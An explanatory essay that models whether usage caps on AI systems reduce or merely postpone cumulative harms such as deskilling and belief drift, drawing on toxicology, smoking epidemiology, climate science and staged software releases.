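# Harms that build up with exposure to AI, and whether usage caps reduce them or only delay them

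## Harm per event, harm by accumulation, and what a volume cap limits

AI systems can harm users through a single bad output, or through long use in which no single output does measurable damage. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't, and the user takes both. That exchange caused all of the harm, and anyone who reads the transcript can find the sentence responsible. Now suppose a radiologist reads scans with an AI assistant for a year and then, on a day when the assistant is out of service, misses tumours that she would once have caught. No single scan caused this, and a colleague checking her assisted work case by case might find nothing wrong.

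Both cases are hypothetical, although Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, cite evidence of something like the radiologist's decline among endoscopists. An obvious response is to limit how much people use the system. If the chatbot gives fewer answers, it will give fewer dangerous ones. The effect on the radiologist is much less clear. If her hospital halves the number of scans she may read with AI each day, she might keep more of her skill, or she might lose just as much over two years instead of one.

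*Per-event harm* is harm that a single use or output can cause in full, so the expected total is the number of events times the harm per event. *Cumulative-exposure harm* depends on a person's or group's history of exposure, and may be undetectable after any one use. *Deskilling*, as in the radiologist's case, is the loss of an ability that a person already had, and researchers measure it by testing how people perform once the AI is taken away. A student who never learns to write a proof because a chatbot always supplies it also loses something, but this isn't deskilling because the student never had the skill. *Belief drift* is a gradual change in a person's beliefs over many interactions, beyond what new evidence warrants.

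Several other terms come from the study of drugs and poisons. The *dose* is total exposure over a stated period, counted in tasks, messages, minutes or sessions, and the *dose rate* is exposure per unit of time, such as messages per day. A *volume cap* limits the dose rate. The *dose-response curve* relates the amount of exposure to the size of the harm; it might be a straight line, or it might stay flat for a long stretch and then climb. A *threshold* is a level of accumulated harm beyond which the consequences become serious or hard to reverse. *Recovery* is the rate at which time or practice undoes accumulated harm. One plausible source of recovery is *unassisted practice*, doing a task without AI where one would otherwise have its help. The *horizon* is the period over which one adds up the harm, such as a school year, a career, or the time until a company fixes a fault.

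### Two senses of "cumulative"

If one chatbot answer in a million contains a dangerous error, ten million answers will contain about ten. Each error does harm independently of the others, even though the total damage could fairly be called cumulative. The expected total is the same whether ten million people ask one question each or a hundred thousand people ask a hundred each.

People also call a harm cumulative when a person's history of use changes them, so that they are slightly different by the hundredth use. It then matters a great deal how the exposure is distributed. If a thousand analysts each wrote one AI-assisted report, probably none of them would be affected, but a single analyst who wrote all thousand might lose the ability to write one unaided. The subject here is harm that depends on a person's history in this way, and independent accidents that add up are discussed only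 for contrast.

Which remedies make sense depends on whether the harm comes from single events or builds up. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes the standard procedure of European content law, in which a user reports an item and the platform assesses and removes it. This works when an identifiable item does the harm, but it works badly for what the think tank calls a cascade, where no single interaction is the cause. The paper gives an example from social media. Recommendation algorithms served 14-year-old Molly Russell more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide in the last six months of her life, so removing any one of them would hardly have changed what she saw.

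The Centre for Future Generations also separates cumulative harms to individuals from collective harms, which arise when the same mechanisms act on millions of people and weaken the facts and sources they share. Collective harm can be cumulative in either sense. Many separate deceptions add up to a sum of events. When a profession slowly loses the people able to train its juniors, the harm depends on the profession's history, as it can for a person.

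This kind of harm is also easy to neglect. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that a classifier can detect a toxic or illegal output in the text, whereas assessing damage to somebody's thinking may require following that person within and across many dialogues. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for 2025 and found 10 out of roughly 18,000 on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search misses some papers, so the true counts are probably somewhat higher, but still small.

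### What exposure consists of

A claim that harm depends on exposure needs a definition of exposure. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) makes the most explicit attempt at one, borrowing from environmental health. Regulators once assessed chemicals one at a time and judged each acceptable, although people were exposed to all of them together. Šucha argues that "low-risk" AI, meaning applications too mild to trigger the stricter duties of laws such as the EU AI Act, may act as a contaminant in the same way. A recommendation feed, a predictive keyboard and a convenient assistant might each be judged acceptable but together change how a person pays attention or makes decisions.

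He describes a person's exposure along five dimensions:

- frequency, or how often the person interacts with AI-mediated systems;
- duration, which covers both the length of each episode and total exposure over a lifetime;
- intensity, the degree to which a system actively shapes thinking through personalisation and the pursuit of engagement;
- diversity, the number and variety of systems in use at the same time;
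- developmental timing, the stage of life at which the exposure comes.

The exposures might then combine in any of three ways. They might simply add up. They might interact, so that a curated feed together with AI-mediated friendships does more than the two would do separately. Or they might do almost nothing until total exposure passes a critical level. (That critical level is an amount of exposure. A threshold as defined above is an amount of harm, and the two need not coincide.)

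Šucha offers a framework but collected no data. He gives no unit for adding an hour of feed to an hour of chat, and no dose-response curve for any of the effects that worry him. The journal labelled the article "Hypothesis and Theory". He is open about this, and says his hypothesis about attention would weaken if long-running studies found no changes beyond those explained by people's existing traits, or found that the changes were fully reversible. He proposes to spend the first three years of any programme testing whether cumulative exposure predicts anything after accounting for demographic differences, and accepts that the case for intensive governance is weaker if it doesn't. He also concedes that the analogy with chemicals is imperfect, because people use technology as conscious agents and do not just absorb it.

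That last concession matters more for caps than Šucha suggests. A person who reaches a limit can open a different app. Even if nobody does, most volume caps limit only the frequency and part of the duration of use, within a single product. They don't change the intensity, diversity or developmental timing of exposure. If Šucha is right that exposure adds up across systems, a cap on one product limits only part of a person's total exposure.

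### What each kind of cap limits

The term "usage limits" commonly refers to five arrangements that restrict different things. The last caps the exposure of a population rather than a person, so it is only loosely a volume cap.

| Kind of cap | Quantity it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user message limit | Messages per person in a time window | Use of other models and products |
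| Session limit | Length of one conversation or sitting | The number of sessions, and so the dose |
| Daily time limit | Minutes per person per day | What the person does with those minutes |
| Ceiling on the share of tasks done with AI | Assisted tasks as a fraction of all tasks | The number of assisted tasks, if the workload grows |
| Release to a fraction of users | Number of people exposed | The dose of each person who has access |

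Message limits are the most familiar volume caps, but they can still allow heavy use. OpenAI allowed subscribers on two of its ChatGPT plans 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours, or up to 1,280 a day. Anyone who reached the limit could continue with a smaller version of the model until the window reset, so the cap restricted access to one model but left the person's exposure to AI largely unchanged. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, everyday text chats on the free plan have no limit apart from safeguards against abuse.

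The effect of a cap also depends on the length of its window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies a five-hour limit and a weekly limit on most of its paid plans. Anthropic explains to its government customers that the five-hour limit restricts short bursts of use and the weekly limit restricts total use over seven days. The weekly limit is the relevant one for a harm that builds up over months, because a five-hour limit by itself would mostly change how a person spreads the same work over the day.

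None of these limits is meant to protect users' skills or beliefs. Anthropic says it adjusts its limits for capacity and fair access, and customers can buy extra credits to continue past them. On a Standard business seat, OpenAI estimates 5 to 45 messages per five hours with GPT-6 Astra and 35 to 285 with GPT-6.1 Terra, presumably because Astra costs more to run. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that existing quotas are imposed for financial reasons. They would like quotas based on the user's well-being, and they prefer hard limits to reminders because they expect people who over-rely on AI to ignore reminders. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

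Of the different kinds of usage cap, session limits do the least to limit a person's total use. When a ChatGPT conversation fills up, OpenAI tells free users that they can start a new one right away. Draft Chinese rules for human-like AI services would have had providers ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but users could still have decided how many sessions to have. A session limit could still help if the harm develops within one very long conversation, because starting a new one removes much of the context the system was using. In that case the benefit comes from interrupting the conversation, and the person's total weekly use may not fall.

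Daily time limits cap exposure, at least within one product. OpenAI (2026) set the limit for ChatGPT's voice mode at three hours a day on its Plus plan, which still permits about 1,100 hours a year, and at 15 hours a day on a more expensive plan, which is nearly all of a person's waking hours. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personas, set a limit of two hours a day for under-18s as a step towards ending their open-ended chats altogether (Fortune, 2025). But minutes may be the wrong unit to count. The Centre for Future Generations reviewed the research on social media and concluded that how people use a platform matters more than duration alone. If the same holds for chatbots, an hour spent arguing with one would have different effects from an hour spent copying from it, though both would count the same towards the cap.

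Unlike the other caps, a cap on the share of tasks done with AI reserves some of the work for the person. If a hospital lets a doctor read at most 80 percent of her scans with AI, she still practices unassisted on at least 20 percent. The other caps only stop the AI use, after which she may practice unassisted, switch to another product, or do neither. But a cap on the share doesn't limit her total exposure. If she goes from 50 scans a week to 100, the number she reads with AI can rise from 40 to 80 under the same rule.

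### Containment, and the objection to it

The best-developed argument for limiting volume comes from software engineering. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a handbook for engineers who keep large services running, recommends sending a small part of the traffic to a new version first and comparing the results with the rest. If a defect makes the new version fail 20 percent of the requests it handles, releasing it to 5 percent of the traffic means that 1 percent of all requests fail instead of 20 percent, and the engineers still learn about the defect. The damage is proportional to the traffic exposed, and it stops when they withdraw the release.

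In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) apply this thinking to advanced AI models. Their toolkit for developers includes caps on the number of prompts a model accepts in a given time, the calls it makes to other software, its end users, and the applications built on it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, which suddenly makes autonomous agents practical, and some of those agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards, and then raises the limit again.

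Containment works because the postponed use takes place after the repair. Suppose a fault hurts one person in every 10,000 conversations, and a service with a million conversations a day takes thirty days to find and fix it. Without a cap, the fault hurts 3,000 people. With a cap at half the volume, it hurts 1,500. The cap prevents the other 1,500 injuries rather than delaying them, because the conversations that people put off until the following month go through a system that no longer has the fault.

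The same argument is harder to apply to deskilling or belief drift, partly because these harms may take longer to detect. Google assumes that finding and reversing a fault takes about as long with a small release as with a full one, which is reasonable when failed requests show up at once. But suppose a loss of skill becomes noticeable only after about a thousand assisted tasks. Halving everyone's rate of use then doubles the time until anyone notices, and by then each user has lost as much skill as they would have at detection without the cap. The cap still reduces the damage done between discovery and repair, though that reduction may be large or very small.

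Releasing the system to a fraction of users avoids this problem in principle. The early group builds up exposure at the normal rate and shows the damage at the normal time, while other users are still unexposed. This works only if the trial lasts for months and somebody tests the group with the AI switched off. Software teams don't usually wait that long, and Google notes that a team that releases daily can't run a single trial for even a week. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that some bad outcomes take time to develop, such as job losses that leave a critical industry vulnerable, but they don't cover methods for monitoring these wider social effects.

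There may also be no fault to repair. An assistant that reads scans perfectly could erode a radiologist's skills faster than a mediocre assistant would, since she would have less reason to look for herself. The remedy would then have to be a different design. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest assistants that ask the user to supply or check a step before giving the full answer, though so far this is only a proposal with a few toy examples. If such a design preserved people's skills, a cap that limited exposure until the design was available would be worth having.

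If no repair is expected, the objection to caps is that they only delay the harm. Suppose an analyst permanently loses the ability to write a report unaided once she has written a thousand with AI. At ten reports a day, she loses it after 100 working days. Under a cap of five a day, she loses it after 200. The cap halves her exposure over the first 100 days and prevents the loss in that period, but over a thirty-year career it only lets her keep the ability for 100 more working days.

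But the objection holds only if she eventually writes all thousand reports and recovers nothing on the evenings, weekends and unassisted days in between.

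## When a cap lowers total harm and when it only delays it

The arithmetic behind the objection is short. Let *r* be the number of tasks a person does with AI each week, *k* the skill that each of those tasks costs her, and *t* the number of weeks. If she recovers nothing, her accumulated loss *S* is

S = k·r·t

and she reaches a threshold *H* after H/(k·r) weeks. Halving *r* doubles that time and changes nothing else. Since r·t is simply her dose, two people who have done the same number of assisted tasks have lost the same amount of skill, however quickly they did them.

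Suppose, using invented numbers, that each assisted task lowers a worker's score on a 100-point skill test by 0.01 points, and that the threshold is a loss of 10 points. At 40 assisted tasks a week, she loses 0.4 points a week and reaches the threshold in week 25. Under a cap of 20 tasks a week, she loses 0.2 points a week and reaches it in week 50.

Climate scientists reason in the same way about carbon dioxide, which accumulates in the atmosphere. *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), an Oxford University press release, reports a study by the physicist Myles Allen and his team. They found that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon between 1750 and 2500 would most likely cause a peak warming of 2°C, and that emitting the same amount more slowly wouldn't prevent it. Someone who says that usage caps only delay harm is in effect claiming that skill loss also depends on total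 use, not on how quickly that use adds up.

### Whether the postponed use ever takes place

Even if lost skill does behave like that, the worker's final loss depends on what happens to the tasks above the cap. Suppose she is an archivist with 2,000 letters to translate, and she translates them all with AI. A cap that cuts her pace from 40 letters a week to 20 means she finishes in 100 weeks instead of 50. She loses 20 points either way because her total use is the same, so the cap only delays the loss.

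Homework isn't postponed like this. Over a 40-week school year, a pupil who does 40 exercises a week with AI does 1,600 of them and loses 16 points. With a cap of 20 a week, he does 800 and loses 8. He doesn't do the other 800 with AI in the summer, because he has already done them himself or skipped them. The cap halves the harm because the length of the school year is fixed, while the total number of exercises he does with AI is not.

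A cap therefore only delays harm for the archivist, but it lowers the pupil's total harm. Much professional work is closer to the pupil's. A radiologist's scans keep arriving and have to be read soon, so if a cap limits how many she can read with AI, she reads the rest unaided or a colleague reads them, and very few are postponed to the next year.

This reply is weaker over a long horizon, because if nothing ever heals, a cap can do a lot over a school year but very little over a career. If what matters is whether the worker crosses the threshold at all, the cap makes a difference only over periods that end between week 25 and week 50, as a school year does. A thirty-year career contains about 1,500 weeks, and she spends nearly all of them past the threshold with or without the cap. A loss also can't keep growing in proportion to use forever. On a test marked out of 100, a worker who started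 with full marks would score zero after 250 weeks without the cap, or 500 weeks with it.

### Recovery puts a ceiling on the loss

People do relearn things, however. Suppose that each week the worker regains a fraction λ of whatever she has lost so far. Her loss then changes at the rate

dS/dt = k·r − λ·S

where k·r is what she loses in a week and λ·S is what she gets back. At first *S* is small, so she gets almost nothing back and the loss grows much as it did before. As the loss grows, so does the weekly recovery, until the two are equal. Setting dS/dt to zero gives the level at which the loss stops growing:

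S = k·r/λ

In this formula, the ceiling is proportional to her rate of use, so halving the rate halves the ceiling, however many years she continues. If she starts with no loss, her loss at time t is S(t) = (k·r/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt)), which rises towards the ceiling.

If the worker in the example regains 3 percent of her loss each week (λ = 0.03), half of any loss heals in about 23 weeks. Without the cap, her loss then levels off at 13.3 points, crossing the threshold of 10 in about week 46. With the cap, it levels off at 6.7 points and never reaches the threshold.

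This case also has a parallel in the climate. Carbon Brief's *A new way to assess global warming potential of short-lived pollutants* explains that methane lasts only a short time in the atmosphere, so constant methane emissions hold the temperature roughly constant, while constant carbon dioxide emissions raise it year after year.

The result for the worker depends heavily on the recovery rate, and 3 percent a week is a convenient choice. Other rates give other answers:

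| Share of the loss regained each week | 40 assisted tasks a week | Cap of 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | Crosses in week 25 | Crosses in week 50 |
| 1 percent | Crosses in about week 29 | Crosses in about week 69 |
| 3 percent | Crosses in about week 46 | Levels off at 6.7 points |
| 5 percent | Levels off at 8 points | Levels off at 4 points |

The cap prevents her from crossing the threshold only if she regains between 2 and 4 percent a week. If she recovers more slowly, she still crosses it, but much later. If she recovers faster, she would stay below it even without the cap, though the cap still halves her loss.

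The level of the cap can also determine whether it prevents the harm or only delays it. At 3 percent recovery, any cap of 30 tasks a week or fewer keeps her below the threshold permanently, but a cap of 35 only delays the crossing from week 46 to week 65.

With recovery, a cap also keeps the archivist below the threshold, even though her total use never falls. If she recovers 3 percent of her loss each week, translating 2,000 letters in 50 weeks leaves her 10.4 points down, past the threshold, while taking 100 weeks leaves her 6.3 points down. So the objection holds only if both of its conditions are met. If she recovers at a reasonable rate, spreading the same exposure over a longer time lowers the peak damage.

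Ecotoxicologists use equations of the same form. *Computationally Efficient Implementation of a Novel Algorithm* describes a model of how chemicals kill organisms. In the model, damage builds up and heals in this way, and an individual's risk of dying rises only once the damage passes a threshold, which varies between individuals. Workers' thresholds presumably vary too, and a cap that holds everyone's loss at 6.7 points does not help a person whose work becomes unsafe after a loss of 5.

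A short study may not show whether people recover. The toxicologists Rozman and Doull argue in *The Role of Time as a Quantifiable Variable of Toxicity* that the absolute length of time matters less than the ratio between the half-life and the period of observation. When the observation is much shorter than the half-life, damage follows the total dose, as if there were no recovery. After four weeks, the uncapped worker in the example has lost 1.5 points if she recovers at 3 percent a week and 1.6 if she doesn't recover, a difference too small for an ordinary skill test to detect. After a year, the figures are 10.5 and 20.8. A month-long trial could therefore show a real loss of skill without showing whether a cap would prevent the loss or postpone it.

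The equation also leaves out where recovery comes from. If it comes from unassisted practice, a worker who does all 40 of her weekly tasks with AI may not recover at all, while a colleague whose cap leaves her 20 tasks to do alone still recovers. In that case, the uncapped worker crosses the threshold in week 25 (the top left cell of the table), and the capped worker levels off at 6.7 points. But if the capped worker uses a different AI product for those 20 tasks, her exposure is no lower and she gets no practice.

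Another simplification is that *r* stays the same as her skill falls. A person who has become worse at a task has more reason to hand it over, and *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) traces the long-run risk to that feedback between reliance and skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a model of skill loss to data from four domains and estimates forgetting rates between 0.002 and 0.047, some per session and some per month. The table above depends instead on how fast skill comes back.

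### When the pace itself matters

So far, each assisted task has reduced the worker's skill by the same amount, whether she did five that day or fifty. Toxicologists have a simple way to drop this assumption. Under Haber's rule, the harm from a gas depends on its concentration *C* multiplied by the exposure time *t*, so an hour at one concentration does as much damage as half an hour at twice the concentration. *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* re-evaluates the raw data from earlier inhalation studies and finds that this product does not always predict deaths well. A load of the form Cⁿ·t, with an exponent *n* other than 1, often predicts them much better.

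For AI use, *r* takes the place of *C*. A person with a fixed dose *D* to get through needs D/r weeks, so

load = rⁿ·t = D·rⁿ⁻¹

and halving the rate multiplies the load by 2¹⁻ⁿ. If *n* is 2, the load falls by half. If *n* is 1, nothing changes, which is the original objection again. If *n* is 0.5, the load rises by 41 percent, and a cap that spreads the same use over a longer time makes things worse.

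With AI, *n* could be above or below 1. A man who sends a chatbot 300 messages in one night, with nobody else to talk to, might drift further from his earlier beliefs than if he had sent ten a day for a month, which would put *n* above 1. But if the harm is a habit of turning to the chatbot whenever a problem comes up, and the habit grows with the number of days on which he does so, then ten messages on each of thirty days would do more damage than 300 at once. Some poisons seem to work this way. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids* gives an equation for them that puts the exponent on time instead of concentration. If the effect depends on C·t², halving the concentration and doubling the time doubles the effect.

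The formula is less useful for exposure that comes and goes, as AI use does. Suppose *n* = 2, and over a five-day working week one person does 40 assisted tasks on Monday and none afterwards, while another does eight every day. Squaring each day's tasks and adding the results gives 1,600 for the first person and 320 for the second. Replacing each day's tasks with the five-day average before squaring and adding gives 320 for both. *Are Toxic Load-Based Toxicity Models Consistent with Experimental Observations?* (Slawik, Silva and colleagues, 2016) tested five such ways of extending the formula on rats breathing hydrogen cyanide at varying concentrations, and none of them predicted the deaths well.

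The best time window for a cap depends on whether bursts of use do extra damage. If they do, a five-hour limit like Anthropic's could prevent more harm than a weekly one, even when the weekly total stays the same. If only average use matters, the five-hour limit adds no benefit.

There may also be a rate of use that does no lasting harm. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* gives a modified Haber rule in which only the concentration above some threshold C₀ counts, so the load is (C − C₀)^β·t. A worker might have such a threshold if a certain amount of unassisted practice each week kept her skill intact. If the threshold were 20 assisted tasks a week and β were 1, a cap of 20 would prevent the harm however long she worked. A cap of 30 would reduce it by a third for the same total number of tasks.

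### When the first uses do most of the damage

A dose-response curve can be steep at the start and flat afterwards. A student who finds out in the first week of term that a chatbot will write his proofs might stop attempting them at once, so that the next thousand proofs make little difference. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the loss approaches a maximum of 10 points and the first 100 assisted tasks cost half of that:

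S = 10·D/(D + 100)

Someone who does 2,000 assisted tasks in a year loses 9.5 points. If a cap halves her use to 1,000, she loses 9.1. To halve the harm, the cap would have to limit her to about 91 tasks a year, or fewer than two a week. Companies' current message limits, which can allow more than a thousand messages a day, would be far out on the flat part of a curve like this one. Starting later would protect her better than using the system more slowly, if she used the extra time well, such as by learning the skill first.

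If the curve instead stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs, a cap set just below the bend prevents nearly all of the harm without restricting light users. Unless the curve has been measured, no one setting a cap can know which case applies.

### The same use spread over more people

A cap on each user's messages doesn't necessarily reduce the total number a company serves. Anthropic adjusts its limits based on capacity, and computing power that the limits keep one customer from using can go to another. The same number of messages then goes to more people, each of whom gets fewer.

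If *N* people share a volume *V* equally, and h(D) is the harm to one person from a dose *D*, the total harm is N·h(V/N). How this changes as *N* grows depends on the curvature of *h*. Take 1,000 assisted tasks, done either by one person or by ten people with 100 tasks each:

- With a straight line of 0.01 points per task, the total is 10 points in either case.
- With a curve that bends upwards, such as D²/100,000, one person loses 10 points, and ten people lose 1 point between them.
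- With the flattening curve from the student's case, one person loses 9.1 points, and ten people lose 5 points each, or 50 in all.

When harm sets in at a threshold, spreading the work over more people can lower or raise the total harm, depending on the volume. In the earlier example, an analyst loses the ability to write a report unaided after a thousand assisted ones. If ten analysts split 1,000 assisted reports evenly, none of them loses it. If they split 10,000, all ten do, whereas only one would have if a single analyst had handled them all.

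Adding up points across people also hides how the loss is distributed, which an employer would care about. If one of a hospital's ten radiologists has lost most of her skill, the other nine can still check her work and train juniors. If all ten have lost a little, the hospital may be better or worse off, depending on how close each of them is to making dangerous mistakes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that averages can also conceal a subgroup that suffers most of the harm.

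### What delay is worth

Even if the harm is permanent and the postponed use does take place, a cap can still lower the total if the system changes before the capped worker catches up. In the example without recovery, suppose the developer releases a redesigned assistant in week 30 that no longer reduces its users' skill. By then the uncapped worker has lost 12 points and crossed the threshold. The capped worker has lost 6 and will never cross it, because she does her remaining tasks with the new design.

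The cap's benefit depends heavily on when the repair comes. If it comes before week 25, neither worker has crossed the threshold, though the cap still saves some points. If it comes after week 50, both have crossed it. If it never comes, the cap only lets a worker keep more skill for a while. This benefit is modest for the archivist. Over five years, the cap reduces the sum of her weekly losses by about a tenth.

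The case for delaying harm is strongest when a threshold applies to a whole society, because there is no natural end to the period in which it could be crossed and the consequences may be permanent. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how smaller harms from AI could accumulate until they pass critical thresholds and lead to catastrophe. If those harms don't heal, a lower rate of use only delays the catastrophe unless something else changes, and the benefit depends on what people do in the meantime.

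Researchers first have to measure the harm. Li and colleagues describe two difficulties besides the lack of a single bad output to inspect. First, the cause of a gradual harm is hard to establish. When a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, the isolation may be leading the person to use the assistant, or both. Second, researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long, and against what baseline.

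The developer also has to repair the underlying problem. Li and colleagues propose different remedies for different causes. An assistant that keeps acting on a mistaken assumption about a user could ask the user to confirm or correct it, while hidden incentives behind its advice call for disclosure or a different objective. They note that limiting conversation length would not address all of these causes. They allow for testing reversible safeguards while better evidence develops, and a cap is easy to reverse. But a cap brings users no lasting benefit if the developer then does no research on the underlying problem.

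Finally, the repair has to arrive in time, and the cap itself may delay it. Suppose researchers can notice the problem only once workers have lost 6 points, and then need 15 weeks to fix the cause. Without a cap, workers lose 6 points by week 15, so the repair arrives in week 30. With a cap, they don't lose 6 points until week 30, so the repair arrives in week 45. By then the capped worker has lost 9 points, instead of the 6 they would have lost if the repair had still arrived in week 30.

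That may be too pessimistic, because researchers who take measurements for longer can detect smaller trends. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of noisy environmental data are needed to detect a steady change. The number is proportional to the ratio of noise to trend, raised to the power of two-thirds. Halving the trend therefore multiplies the wait by about 1.6, in one of their cases from 10.3 years to 16.3. Damage that builds up half as fast would be about a fifth smaller when somebody detects it. If the same rule held for the workers, researchers would notice the capped workers' loss in about week 24 and finish the repair in week 39, after a loss of 7.8 points. The cap would still reduce the harm by about a third, compared with half if it did not delay the repair.

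Regular tests of a small uncapped group, as in a staged release, would keep a cap from delaying the discovery of harm, but the group has to be large enough to reveal it. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) warn in *SQR*, a paper on how LinkedIn tests new features, that "Running slower doesn't mean we are safer." In their example, a feature reduces revenue by 1 percent. Showing it to 10 percent of users for two weeks is too small a test to detect the loss, while showing it to half of them for two days does detect it. The smaller test also loses more revenue, because its exposure equals 1.4 days of the site's full traffic, compared with one day for the larger test. A two-day test would be too short for a loss of skill that takes months to appear, but if the uncapped group were too small, its members would lose their skill and the test would not detect it.

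## The same dose at different rates: poisons, tobacco and radiation

Toxicologists can test directly whether slower exposure reduces harm or only delays it. They give one group of animals a dose quickly and another group the same dose slowly, then compare the damage. The answer depends on the poison, and sometimes differs between two measurements of the same lungs. Studies of smokers and of people exposed to radiation are less controlled, because researchers don't assign the doses, but they cover decades of exposure, which is closer to the length of a career spent working with AI.

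### Poison gases

The German chemist Fritz Haber used his rule during the First World War to compare gases as weapons. He multiplied the concentration of a gas, in milligrams per cubic metre, by the number of minutes it took to kill a cat. A lower product meant a deadlier gas; phosgene's was 450 and chlorine's was 7,500. Witschi (1999) recounts in *Some Notes on the History of Haber's Law* that Haber thought of this as a practical yardstick and knew that it had exceptions.

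For phosgene, concentration multiplied by exposure time predicts death well. Haber's colleague Ferdinand Flury exposed cats to concentrations between 5 and 500 milligrams per cubic metre. In the results that Witschi reprints, every cat with a product of 375 or less survived, one of the three cats at exactly 500 died, and every cat at 750 or more died. Across this hundredfold range, concentration made little difference when the product was the same.

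Hydrogen cyanide behaves differently. One of Flury's cats died after 2 minutes at 500 milligrams, a product of concentration and minutes of 1,000. Another survived 40 minutes at 150 milligrams, a product of 6,000. The data are rough, since one cat died at 40 milligrams with a product of 4,800 and another survived a product of 22,500 at 125 milligrams. Flury thought a slow dose was less deadly because the body breaks down cyanide as it comes in and has time to keep up. He allowed for this by subtracting a constant from the concentration before multiplying by time, though he doubted that any concentration below the constant was harmless. Ten Berge and his colleagues later fitted the formula Cⁿ·t to data of this kind, and its exponent also gives high concentrations extra weight.

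Haber's recorded doubt was about weak concentrations of cyanide, not exposure over years. But the rule clearly has to fail at some point as exposure gets longer. If it didn't, Witschi notes, no limit on prolonged exposure would be safe, because even the faintest trace of a gas would eventually reach a lethal product of concentration and time. The objection that usage caps only delay harm follows the same reasoning. Phosgene's effect on gas exchange in the lungs followed the rule for exposures of five minutes to eight hours, but in a longer, subchronic study, concentration mattered more than the product.

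The result can also depend on what the researchers measure. In experiments with ozone, the amount of protein that leaked into the lungs followed Haber's rule. When another team used the same exposures but measured how fast the cells lining the airways renewed themselves, the effect depended on the concentration rather than the total dose. A toxicologist who ran only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about ozone.

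Hoyle, Chang and colleagues (2010), in *Deviations from Haber’s Law for Multiple Measures of Acute Lung Injury*, found both effects in one experiment. They gave mice the same total dose of chlorine, 100 parts per million multiplied by hours, at four different rates:

| Concentration | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 800 parts per million | 7.5 minutes | No mice alive after 6 hours |
| 400 parts per million | 15 minutes | The most severe lung injury on most measures |
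| 200 parts per million | 30 minutes | All alive after 6 hours |
| 100 parts per million | 60 minutes | All alive after 6 hours, with the least injury on most measures |

When Hoyle and colleagues gave mice the same dose eight times more slowly, all of them survived instead of all dying. Yet the changes in lung function were similar in the 15-, 30- and 60-minute groups, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that the rate didn't matter. The whole experiment took place within hours, so it gives no information about harm that develops over months.

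### A poison whose damage does not heal

Slower exposure helped with cyanide because the body could get rid of it. In 1948 the German pharmacologist Hermann Druckrey described experiments in which slower exposure only delayed the harm. He gave rats butter yellow, a dye that causes liver cancer. At 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, tumours took 350 days to appear, by which time a 200-gram rat had taken in about 1,050 milligrams. At 150 milligrams per kilogram a day, they took 34 days, and the total was 1,020 milligrams. Cutting the daily dose to a tenth delayed the cancer about tenfold but barely changed the total dose needed to cause it.

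Druckrey concluded that the damage was irreversible from the first dose and that each later dose added to it, which he thought was unusual. Most poisons that follow Haber's rule do so only for hours or days, because over longer periods the body repairs some of the damage, so a dose given slowly has to be larger to have the same effect. If people lose the ability to read a scan unaided the way the rats' livers deteriorated, the objection to caps is correct.

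Even then, delaying a harm beyond the end of an animal's life is as good as preventing it. At 1.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, the tumours would have taken more than 800 days, but rats in that group lived for about 500 days on average. Similarly, a cap could prevent harm to a worker if it were so strict that she retired before reaching the threshold. In the earlier example, where a thousand assisted tasks do the damage and nothing heals, such a cap would allow about two assisted tasks every three weeks over a thirty-year career.

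Butter yellow also deviated from Haber's rule. At 5 milligrams per kilogram a day, tumours appeared after 705 days and a total dose of only 688 milligrams, so the dye was more potent per milligram when given slowly. Druckrey's explanation was that rats become more prone to tumours as they age.

### Why pack-years mislead

Epidemiologists often describe a smoker's history in pack-years, the number of 20-cigarette packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years. This is Haber's product with cigarettes in place of gas. Using pack-years to compare harm assumes that 20 cigarettes a day for 20 years does the same harm as 10 a day for 40 years, since both come to 20 pack-years.

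The epidemiologist Julian Peto considers that assumption a serious error. According to Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, part of a series on common misconceptions, the extra lung cancer that smoking causes is roughly proportional to cigarettes per day multiplied by the *fourth power* of the years of smoking. If 20 a day for 20 years counts as 1, his formula gives:

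| Cigarettes per day | Years | Pack-years | Extra yearly rate of lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 16 |

For the same 20 pack-years, the slower smoker ends up with eight times the extra risk per year. The comparison is slightly unfair because, if both started at 15, the faster smoker is 35 at the end and the slower smoker is 55. But the gap is still large when both are 55. Peto reports that after a person quits, the rate of lung cancer stays almost constant for more than a decade, then rises slightly. If we treat the rate as constant after quitting, the slower smoker's total extra risk over the 40 years since both started is about 2.7 times the faster smoker's.

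Smoking less each day lowers a person's risk, provided they don't go on smoking for more years as a result. Over the same 40 years, someone who smokes 10 a day has half the extra risk of someone who smokes 20. Smokers have no fixed number of cigarettes to get through, so cutting the daily number does not by itself add years to the habit. In this respect a smoker is like the pupil whose school year ends on a fixed date, and unlike the archivist with 2,000 letters to translate.

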